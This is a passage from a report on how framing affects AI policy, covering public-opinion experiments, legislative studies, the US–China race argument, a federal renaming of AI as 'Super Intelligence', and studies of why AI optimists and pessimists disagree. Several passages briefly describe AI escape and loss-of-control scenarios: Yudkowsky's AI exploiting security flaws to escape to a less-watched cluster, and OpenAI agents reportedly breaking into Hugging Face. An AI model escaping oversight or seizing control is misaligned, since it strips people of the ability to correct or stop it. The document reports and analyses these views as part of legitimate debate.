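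Whether a plan put safety or innovation first affected people's choices most. They chose plans that put safety first about 56% of the time and plans that put innovation first about 44% of the time. Who should regulate and at what level each made about a quarter as much difference. People preferred safety in workplaces, policing and warfare, and in every country, though the preference was not statistically significant in China. It was weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and senior jobs, a group that includes most policymakers.

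This experiment measured what people want from regulation and did not test how wording changes their minds. But its categories are themselves a frame. Asking people to choose between safety and innovation assumes that innovation isn't a way of keeping people safe, an assumption Andreessen rejects. An accelerationist would rather ask them to choose between a rule that prevents accidents and a medicine that arrives a year sooner. The safety plans might still win that comparison, but a 12-point lead over "innovation" doesn't show that they would.

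### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

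The main survey question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the typical change was much smaller. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in jumps, and it moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

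People who said they had known little about the subject changed the most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This fits the idea that the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them before. But people reported their earlier knowledge only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little.

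The audience was not representative of the general public. Even before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend a talk on a book with that title are probably interested in its argument and more open to it than most. Those who found it ridiculous could stay home or leave without completing the second survey, and 40 people answered only the first. The results therefore don't show how the same talk would affect a random group of Americans.

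There was also no control group, a problem that a perfectly representative audience would not have solved. Some people might have raised their estimates because an hour's discussion of any kind had made the subject more vivid, or because they guessed what the organizers hoped to find. A second audience could have heard a sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan and answered the same questions before and after. Comparing the two audiences could have shown how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Researchers can also assign the material at random, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did with readings for AI experts.

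Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the survey report, so he had an interest in a positive result. But he and Kestin published the figures that make the effect look modest, and they list most of these limitations themselves.

### Why a persuasive message may not be an accurate one

In the *Science Communication* experiment, people randomly assigned to read about AI's benefits became more hopeful, and those assigned to read about its risks became more worried. Since both articles changed readers' opinions, the change isn't evidence of which article described AI better. Similarly, either a good argument or a misleading one could have raised the median in Soares's audience to 70%.

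Messages about risk often had the larger effect. The critical article changed expectations twice as much as the favourable one, and texts about AI's energy use changed more minds than texts about its savings. People generally give bad news more weight than good news, which could explain these results even if the case against AI is no stronger. In both experiments, the two sides also used different examples, one of which may just have been better written.

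A change of opinion doesn't by itself show that a reader was manipulated. Someone who didn't know that data centres use a lot of electricity should think worse of AI's environmental effects after finding out. They have been misled only if the text was false or left out facts that would have changed their mind back. In the experiment, readers of each environmental text were missing the facts in the other, so both groups learned something true while their opinions moved further apart.

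On some questions, researchers could check whether a frame makes people more accurate. They could ask participants to estimate what share of a country's electricity data centres use, and see which text brought the estimates closest to the real figure. They can't do that for the risk of extinction, because there is no measured answer to compare the estimates with.

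## How framing enters lawmaking and government policy

Experiments on how framing affects the public are a poor guide to how legislators will react, because legislators also hear from lobbyists, party leaders and voters. Transcripts of debates show which frames politicians use, but they rarely show that a frame changed a decision, because a senator who has already decided to oppose a rule will still look for a persuasive reason to give. To show that a frame changed a vote, a researcher would have to know how the same senator would have voted on the same bill if people had described it differently.

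### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an experiment on lawmakers. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. The framing also varied, with some emails stressing economic and geopolitical competition and others stressing social and ethical effects.

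The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Compared with the control messages, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message, about 134 would have engaged with a story.

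The experiment shows what gets a legislator's office to look at AI policy, well before anyone decides what the policy should be. A click on a fact sheet is weak evidence of how the legislator will vote, because the person who opens it may be an aide or may be looking for arguments against regulation.

Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical and economic frames did equally well among both Democrats and Republicans. This could mean that both frames interest legislators, or that people who open emails about AI policy don't much care how the sender describes it. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, and legislators who now hear about AI every week might ignore the same emails.

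### What Congress picks up from the public

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied whether members of Congress follow the public's lead on AI. Schiff compared 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames, which could overlap: innovation (economic growth), competition (mostly with China) and ethics (including bias and privacy).

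Over those three years, the ethics frame went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, and the competition frame went from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics frame rose only from 5 or 6% of tweets to about 8%.

Interest in AI was growing everywhere, so any two groups' tweets about it would have seemed to rise together. Schiff therefore used ARIMA, a standard time-series method that allows for trends and momentum, to check whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows how many extra tweets from Congress accompanied a rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing) in the public's tweets. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the two were unrelated.

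| Frame | Extra tweets from Congress per week | Increase over baseline | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

A similar swing in Congress's tweets was associated with only a 2.4% rise in the public's, which suggests that the public was leading Congress. A second method, vector autoregression, predicted each group's output from what all three groups had written in the previous two weeks. It showed the same pattern, with the public's tweets accounting for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

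Schiff concludes that the public leads policymakers on AI in general and on its economic side, but has no special influence on ethics. The evidence for the claim about ethics is weaker. The difference between the estimates for innovation and ethics could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that politicians listen less when the public talks about ethics. People who use the hashtag #AI also aren't representative of the public, and probably include a larger share of enthusiasts. Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect, because the same news could have prompted both the public and policymakers to discuss AI in the same week.

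### Ethics added to an economic agenda

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents gave ethics a striking amount of attention, perhaps more than officials had given the ethics of any earlier technology. But most of the problems they described were economic or geopolitical, and most of the solutions were traditional, such as funding research, training more engineers and opening up data.

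Even when officials discussed an ethical problem, they often gave economic reasons for solving it. For example, they wanted AI to be trustworthy so that more consumers would adopt it. Privacy and transparency received more attention than inequality and human rights. Schiff suggests that engineers can offer technical fixes for privacy, whereas reducing inequality might conflict with the goal of faster innovation. Many documents called for the public to take part in governing AI, but then recommended consulting experts from industry or government.

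Schiff describes ethics as layered onto an older agenda. The proposed remedies are a better measure of the present-harms critics' influence than mentions of "ethics", because they are what the government would actually do. Counting the word alone would suggest that these critics were winning. The documents still can't show what officials would have proposed if nobody had raised ethics. Officials might have left out some of the privacy measures.

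### How AI policy becomes partisan

Between 2019 and 2022, many American politicians had no settled party line on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies this period through a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and four case studies of laws that passed. It looks for four things that could set the parties against each other: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they attach AI to.

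The legislators agreed about AI in general and disagreed when the questions became specific.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

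Only about 2% of the invited legislators took the survey, and about 43 of those who answered were Democrats, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The gaps on policing and weapons are still too large to be due to chance. They match older disagreements between the parties, which suggests that legislators were applying their existing views of the police and the armed forces.

In 2019, an Idaho Republican sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents denied this or called it speculative, supporters argued instead that nobody could see how the software worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

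The bill changed along with the argument for it, so the apparent effect of the new framing on the decision is hard to separate from the effect of the new text. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias, while the amended one only required its makers to open their data and documents to the public. An opponent might have accepted the new argument, or might simply have preferred the weaker law. A trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when judges release defendants without bail, also helped write the bill.

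In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The later debate was more about bias, but the measure also placed greater demands on businesses, so the change in framing may not explain the opposition.

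Two Colorado bills suggest that opposition matters as well as framing. In 2021 a bill about insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had testified against it or asked for big changes, while civil rights and consumer groups had supported it. A year later some Republicans backed an arguably stricter bill, which paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. Racial discrimination was one of several problems under discussion, so the broader framing may have helped the bill, but so may the lack of organized resistance from business.

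Jacobson and colleagues conclude that politicians cooperate more easily when they treat AI as a new problem than when they treat it as part of an existing dispute. They also warn that early agreement can be shallow, since one party may see a weak law as a first step and the other as a way to prevent a stronger one. They expected the parties to move further apart as lobbying became better organized, but Congress has not divided so neatly along party lines. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against punishing states that regulate AI split Republicans from their own administration. All four case studies involve bills that passed, so they can't show how often partisan frames stop a bill.

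### From "a rival will build it" to "do not regulate"

The competition frame that was spreading through Congress in 2019 has become one of the main arguments against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The quotation comes from Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by a law professor that examines how the argument works. Set out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

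1. Advanced AI will bring great military and economic power.
2. A rival will keep building it whatever we do.
3. A lead gained now will last.
4. Safety rules would slow us down enough to lose that lead.
5. Leading will add more to our security than doing without the rules takes away.
6. We should therefore put off regulation until we have won.

A speaker who says "China won't stop" supports only one of the premises. Abiri disputes the claims about a lasting lead, the burden of rules and the net gain in security, but not the rivalry itself.

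Abiri addresses whether leads last by citing a website where users compare models' answers. On that site, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI. Gaps on some standard tests shrank even faster, but partly because scores bunch together as models approach full marks. The best Chinese models were still behind in late 2026, but only by months.

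Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and even says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". That gives regulators too much credit, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally had only small effects on competitiveness. If AI safety rules have similar effects, they would not cause anyone to lose a race. A test that delays a model by a month can't use up a six-month lead, although a dozen separate state approvals might.

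As for security, a country could win the AI race and still suffer an epidemic that someone designed with the help of a model from one of its own companies. Abiri adds more immediate dangers, such as AI-generated propaganda, and the more distant danger of deploying an AI that nobody can control.

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do damage even before a race began, because it encourages countries to see each other as threats. If countries speed up AI development in response, the talk helps create the race it describes, and developers have a reason to cut corners on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted people to look for ways of describing AI that encourage cooperation.

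Critics of the race frame, including Abiri, also say that it serves companies that dislike regulation. This is an argument about motive and does not address whether the frame's premises are true. Not everyone who uses the frame opposes regulation. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the government's aim of strengthening "America's dominance" in AI and also supported California's SB 53.

### Whether the race is real

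There is good evidence that countries and companies are competing. Xi Jinping told senior officials in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged them to master advanced chips. That September, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. After the public call in October to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

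People can also accept every number in Abiri's article and still want to go first, because they think a short lead could be enough. The figures measure how quickly one company copied another's models when people still did most AI research. If AI now speeds up work on its successors, as Amodei says it does, the leader might pull further ahead each month. Even if the lead doesn't grow, a few months with much better hacking tools could let a country do lasting damage to a rival.

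Such a person need not conclude that no country would ever agree to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In the model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and in the harshest version, losing to a country that wins safely is worth 0.

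Suppose the two countries are level and technological uncertainty is at the model's lower setting. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82%, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Racing is then better than pausing only if C is below about 1.6. If C is higher, a country that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

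A country that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning and remains exposed to most of the danger, so pausing alone is in its interest only if C is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the right choice for each country depends on what it expects the other to do, and the main obstacle to a joint pause is distrust. Below 1.6, both countries race. The case for racing is therefore strongest when neither side thinks the harm of a catastrophe would greatly exceed the benefit of victory. It is weaker if losing is bearable. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

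A country that is well behind has more reason to gamble. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader should then pause even if its rival races, and the rival should race.

The model makes a pause look easier than it would be. In the model, a country that pauses can still win, and without any risk, so "pausing" means slower and perfectly safe development. A government asked to give up superintelligence for good would face a much worse bargain. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a pause might fail because neither side could check what the other was doing. Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute are among the co-authors, but readers can check the algebra for themselves.

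They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up in 2023 and 2024. But the American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Governments can evidently lower their estimate of the cost of losing control (C) as well as raise it.

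### Using the race frame and acting on it

American officials have used the race frame to argue for removing AI rules, but it has not decided policy by itself. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, describing its requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. That May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned of losing to China. The Senate removed the measure despite hearing the same warnings.

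In December 2025 Trump tried another approach and ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The lawyers Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues describe the order in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025). In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls this the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight.

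The same president moved in both directions within six months, with China as the rival each time. The race frame can support either policy, because an official who fears China may want American companies to move faster or may want the government to know what they have built. The frame may have influenced the form of the June order, perhaps by making a voluntary system easier to accept than licensing. Nobody outside the White House can tell how much it mattered compared with lobbying or the models' new abilities.

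China's rules are even harder to explain. Its regulators published draft rules on generative AI in 2023, and the final version dropped a general licensing requirement but kept strict controls on content. Abiri presents this as a narrower Chinese form of the same bargain but admits that the evidence is circumstantial, because the government makes such decisions in private. Regulators who wanted to help domestic companies make money would have made the same change.

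### Calling AI "Super Intelligence"

Governments can also frame a technology by naming it. Trump said at a summit in July 2025 that he couldn't stand the word "artificial", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. On 29 September 2026 he signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes wording under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

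The order covers websites, letters and reports but not statutes. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order gives Super Intelligence the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The government's term would therefore include a program that suggests films, while Yudkowsky uses the same term for something that could kill everyone.

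The White House says "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI, better captures the technology's promise. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the change as a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development". If the aim was to quiet those calls, the new name could backfire, because most registered voters polled that month opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and the administration has now applied that term to products they already use.

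The name could also confuse people about what campaigners want. Critics already complain that Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence would outlaw some of today's systems. A voter who has learned the official term might think it would outlaw all of them. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to reserve "super intelligence" for models that come close to that level. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

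Giella found that federal officials have mostly complied, with lapses. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, uses both names, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement still have "AI" in their titles. This finding measures how widely officials use the frame, but not whether it has changed anyone's opinion. Few AI experiments change only the wording, but a survey could test the effect that way. It would give every respondent the legal definition, call the technology "artificial intelligence" for half of them and "Super Intelligence" for the rest, and ask whether the government should regulate it.

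So far the new name hasn't changed anyone's legal duties. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain in place for now, though organizations subject to AI rules must keep track of two vocabularies. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If Congress replaced the current definition of AI with a definition of Super Intelligence that covered only the most powerful models, an employer's hiring software could fall outside rules that apply to it today.

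## Where the arguments of optimists and pessimists part

The American argument over whether to call AI "Super Intelligence" is partly about a word, and Congress could settle that part by passing a definition. A definition couldn't settle whether safety rules would make the US lose the race with China, because that is a question of cause and effect. People often have several such disagreements at once without noticing.

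*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) distinguishes five things people can disagree about: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causes and values. An argument about AI and jobs can involve all five.

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Has AI "displaced" a worker if it has halved her hours? | Agreeing on a meaning, or using two words |
| Present fact | Has AI already reduced the number of entry-level jobs? | Measurement |
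| Forecast | Will most office jobs be gone by 2035? | Waiting, and meanwhile checking who forecasts well |
| Cause | Does new technology create as many jobs as it destroys? | Experiments and comparisons between cases |
| Value | Is it acceptable to make most people richer if some lose their livelihoods? | Persuasion, bargaining or a vote |

Waiting to see whether AI causes human extinction is a poor way to test the forecast that it will. If the forecast is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it, and until then a pessimist can say that the danger is still to come. The useful forecasts are about earlier events that optimists and pessimists expect to turn out differently.

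### Eight years of podcast interviews

Koçak and her colleagues, who work at business schools, applied this scheme to episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman, a computer scientist, interviews AI researchers, executives and critics for two or three hours at a time. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarized what each guest had said about AI's effects. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the summaries with the transcript and combined them. The same three models then broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, labelled each premise as one of the five types, and recorded whether the speaker had stated or only implied it. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most of them supported by four to seven premises.

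Two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries by hand and then reviewed the models' versions. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. Because they worked from the summaries, they couldn't catch arguments that the summaries had left out. They also didn't check the later step, in which the models decided where two arguments conflict.

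The models also labelled each conclusion as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about its topic. A single remark could be optimistic about one topic and pessimistic about another. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine said that the risks of current AI come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable, which counts as optimistic about extinction risk and pessimistic about reliability.

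On extinction, the guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except where one person made both arguments, gives 9,182 pairs. The models labeled a pair contradictory if the same speaker could not hold both conclusions. They labeled 82.0% of the extinction pairs contradictory, compared with 36.9% of 2,358 pairs on jobs and 25.7% of 1,030 pairs on human relationships.

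Most people who seem to disagree about AI's effects on jobs or relationships don't deny each other's claims. Someone who thinks AI will make society richer and someone who thinks it will widen the gap between rich and poor could both be right. The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" hide how compatible views in those debates often are, though views about extinction are much less compatible.

The models sometimes labeled conclusions incompatible when they were not. In 95 pairs, they applied this label but then identified no point on which the arguments clashed. In one such pair, the economist Paul Krugman denied that automation is destroying jobs at an unprecedented rate, while the AI researcher Andrew Ng complained that talk of aligning AGI distracts from problems such as job losses.

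### Mostly causes and forecasts

For the pairs that did contradict each other, the models identified the premises that clashed, and labelled a clash a root if it would remain after the others were resolved. The table shows how the roots divide among the five kinds. The figures in parentheses show each kind's share of all the premises in those arguments, which is the share of roots we would expect if people were equally likely to clash over any premise.

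| Kind of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Present facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitions | 4% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over extinction are about causes and forecasts, and only about a ninth are about values. Values matter much more in the debate about relationships. But the two sides of that debate reached only 65 conclusions in total, too few to show that people clash over values more often than the number of value premises would predict.

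Koçak and colleagues write that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts". This is true only relative to how many facts the speakers mention, since nearly a fifth of the roots on extinction were factual. People also tend to cite facts they expect their listeners to accept, so clashes over facts should be less common than the parentheses suggest.

Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will recover without help. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average is an emergency if it harms many of them. Research on automation could bring them closer on the first two questions, but Dalio could accept all of it and still want an emergency plan.

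Better data might not settle the disagreement about relationships with AI. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman is concerned about AI personas on dating platforms because he thinks real human interaction is preferable, a view he could hold even if Kuyda's figure were 100%.

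### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with developers building systems as smart as a cat before anything smarter and adding guardrails as they go. Engineers made turbojets safe in a similar way, by refining designs over decades. If some AI systems go rogue, he said, people can use good ones against them. He added that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

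Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while modifying itself. He didn't say outright that no complex software has ever managed this, so the models added that premise. He also said there is no second chance after extinction.

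The models found seven points of conflict between the two men and treated three as roots:

- **Forecast:** Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
- **Cause:** Can good AI systems counter rogue ones in time to make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- **Fact:** Does the historical pattern of countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no second attempt?

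The models classified the other four conflicts, including the one between turbojets and perpetual motion, as consequences of the forecast. This seems doubtful, because Yampolskiy could agree that superintelligence will arrive slowly and still deny that any number of patches adds up to a guarantee. "Fact" is also an odd label for a question about disasters that haven't happened. The percentages in the table depend on thousands of judgements like these.

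Koçak and her colleagues say that LeCun and Yampolskiy don't disagree about values, because both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun concludes that the risk is manageable and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety, but these conclusions are compatible. Airlines, for example, manage the risk of turbojet failure, although nobody can guarantee that an engine will never fail. The two men may therefore also disagree about how small a risk of extinction is acceptable, which is a question of values that neither of them addressed.

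Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky have a more basic disagreement, over whether the arguments that AI could cause human extinction hold up. Andreessen says these arguments make no testable predictions and contradict themselves, because they require a machine clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to follow rules blindly. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which a system trained on internet-connected computers finds security flaws, escapes to a less closely watched cluster and improves itself until it can kill everyone. Part of that scenario became less hypothetical when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

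The models labelled one root of this dispute as factual and the other as causal. But the two men mainly disagree about what counts as evidence, which isn't one of the five types. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate such disputes from ordinary ones.

### Values that nobody disputes

A method that searches for conflicts can't find a value that both sides hold. If LeCun and Yampolskiy both believed that technology should lead to utopia, they wouldn't disagree about it, and the belief wouldn't appear in the table. The small share of disagreements over values therefore doesn't show whether the two sides share a utopian goal.

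Speakers also left values unstated more often than anything else, only implying 42.5% of their value premises, compared with 39.7% of definitions, 32.3% of causal claims, 9% of facts and 5% of forecasts. Koçak and her colleagues reply that the models recovered the unstated premises and included them in the comparison. But the models supplied only what an argument needed to make sense. Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could escape doesn't need a premise about settling other galaxies, so there was no reason for the models to add one, even if he hopes for it.

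Koçak and her colleagues have published their analysis datasets, so someone could still count the value premises that appear on both sides instead of those that conflict. Opposition to extinction would probably be the most common shared premise, so the next most common ones would be more interesting.

The choice of podcast also affects the results. Koçak and her colleagues describe the guests as expert or "expert-adjacent" and note that the show's conversations tend towards scientific and technological arguments. Of the 3,215 topic labels the models gave the conclusions, 427 were for the pace of AI development and 209 for extinction, but only 50 were for bias and discrimination. The list of 107 topics has no entry for religion or for the workers who label training data. A study of sermons and union speeches might well find more conflict over values.

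In some pairs, one guest spoke in 2019 and the other in 2025, so a few of the disagreements over forecasts might have disappeared if both had spoken in the same month.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Some optimists may not have come across the pessimists' arguments. Severin Field investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics.

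Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The podcast guests divided similarly. Those optimistic about avoiding extinction mostly described AI as something people design, while pessimists mostly described it as something whose abilities and failures emerge unexpectedly.

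The beliefs within each cluster are more loosely connected than the cluster names suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Among the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

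Many of the experts knew little about AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Twenty-one percent knew the term at least fairly well, though Field's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

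Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who almost certainly knew the terms already, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

A reading test could have helped separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: an explanation of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several new technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text,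 which is too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect.

Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. People already interested in AI safety were probably overrepresented among them. The survey also predates the advances of 2025 and 2026. At the time, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it.

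### Eight weeks of argument

Much longer exposure to the other side's arguments also changed few minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find exactly where they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in 2025.

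The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events over a year or two, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

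They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The table gives the median answers to this and other questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
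| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

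The sceptics barely changed their estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

Each group could summarize the other's case well, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't be the main reason these 22 people disagreed. They were unusually hard to reconcile, though, because the institute had chosen the sceptics from a 2022 tournament in which they had discussed AI risk with experts and remained unconvinced. Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify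 either way.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed about more than you would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought AI would almost certainly overtake human thinking this century, and both saw a substantial chance of terrible harm in the next thousand years. They mainly disagreed about when that harm might come. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

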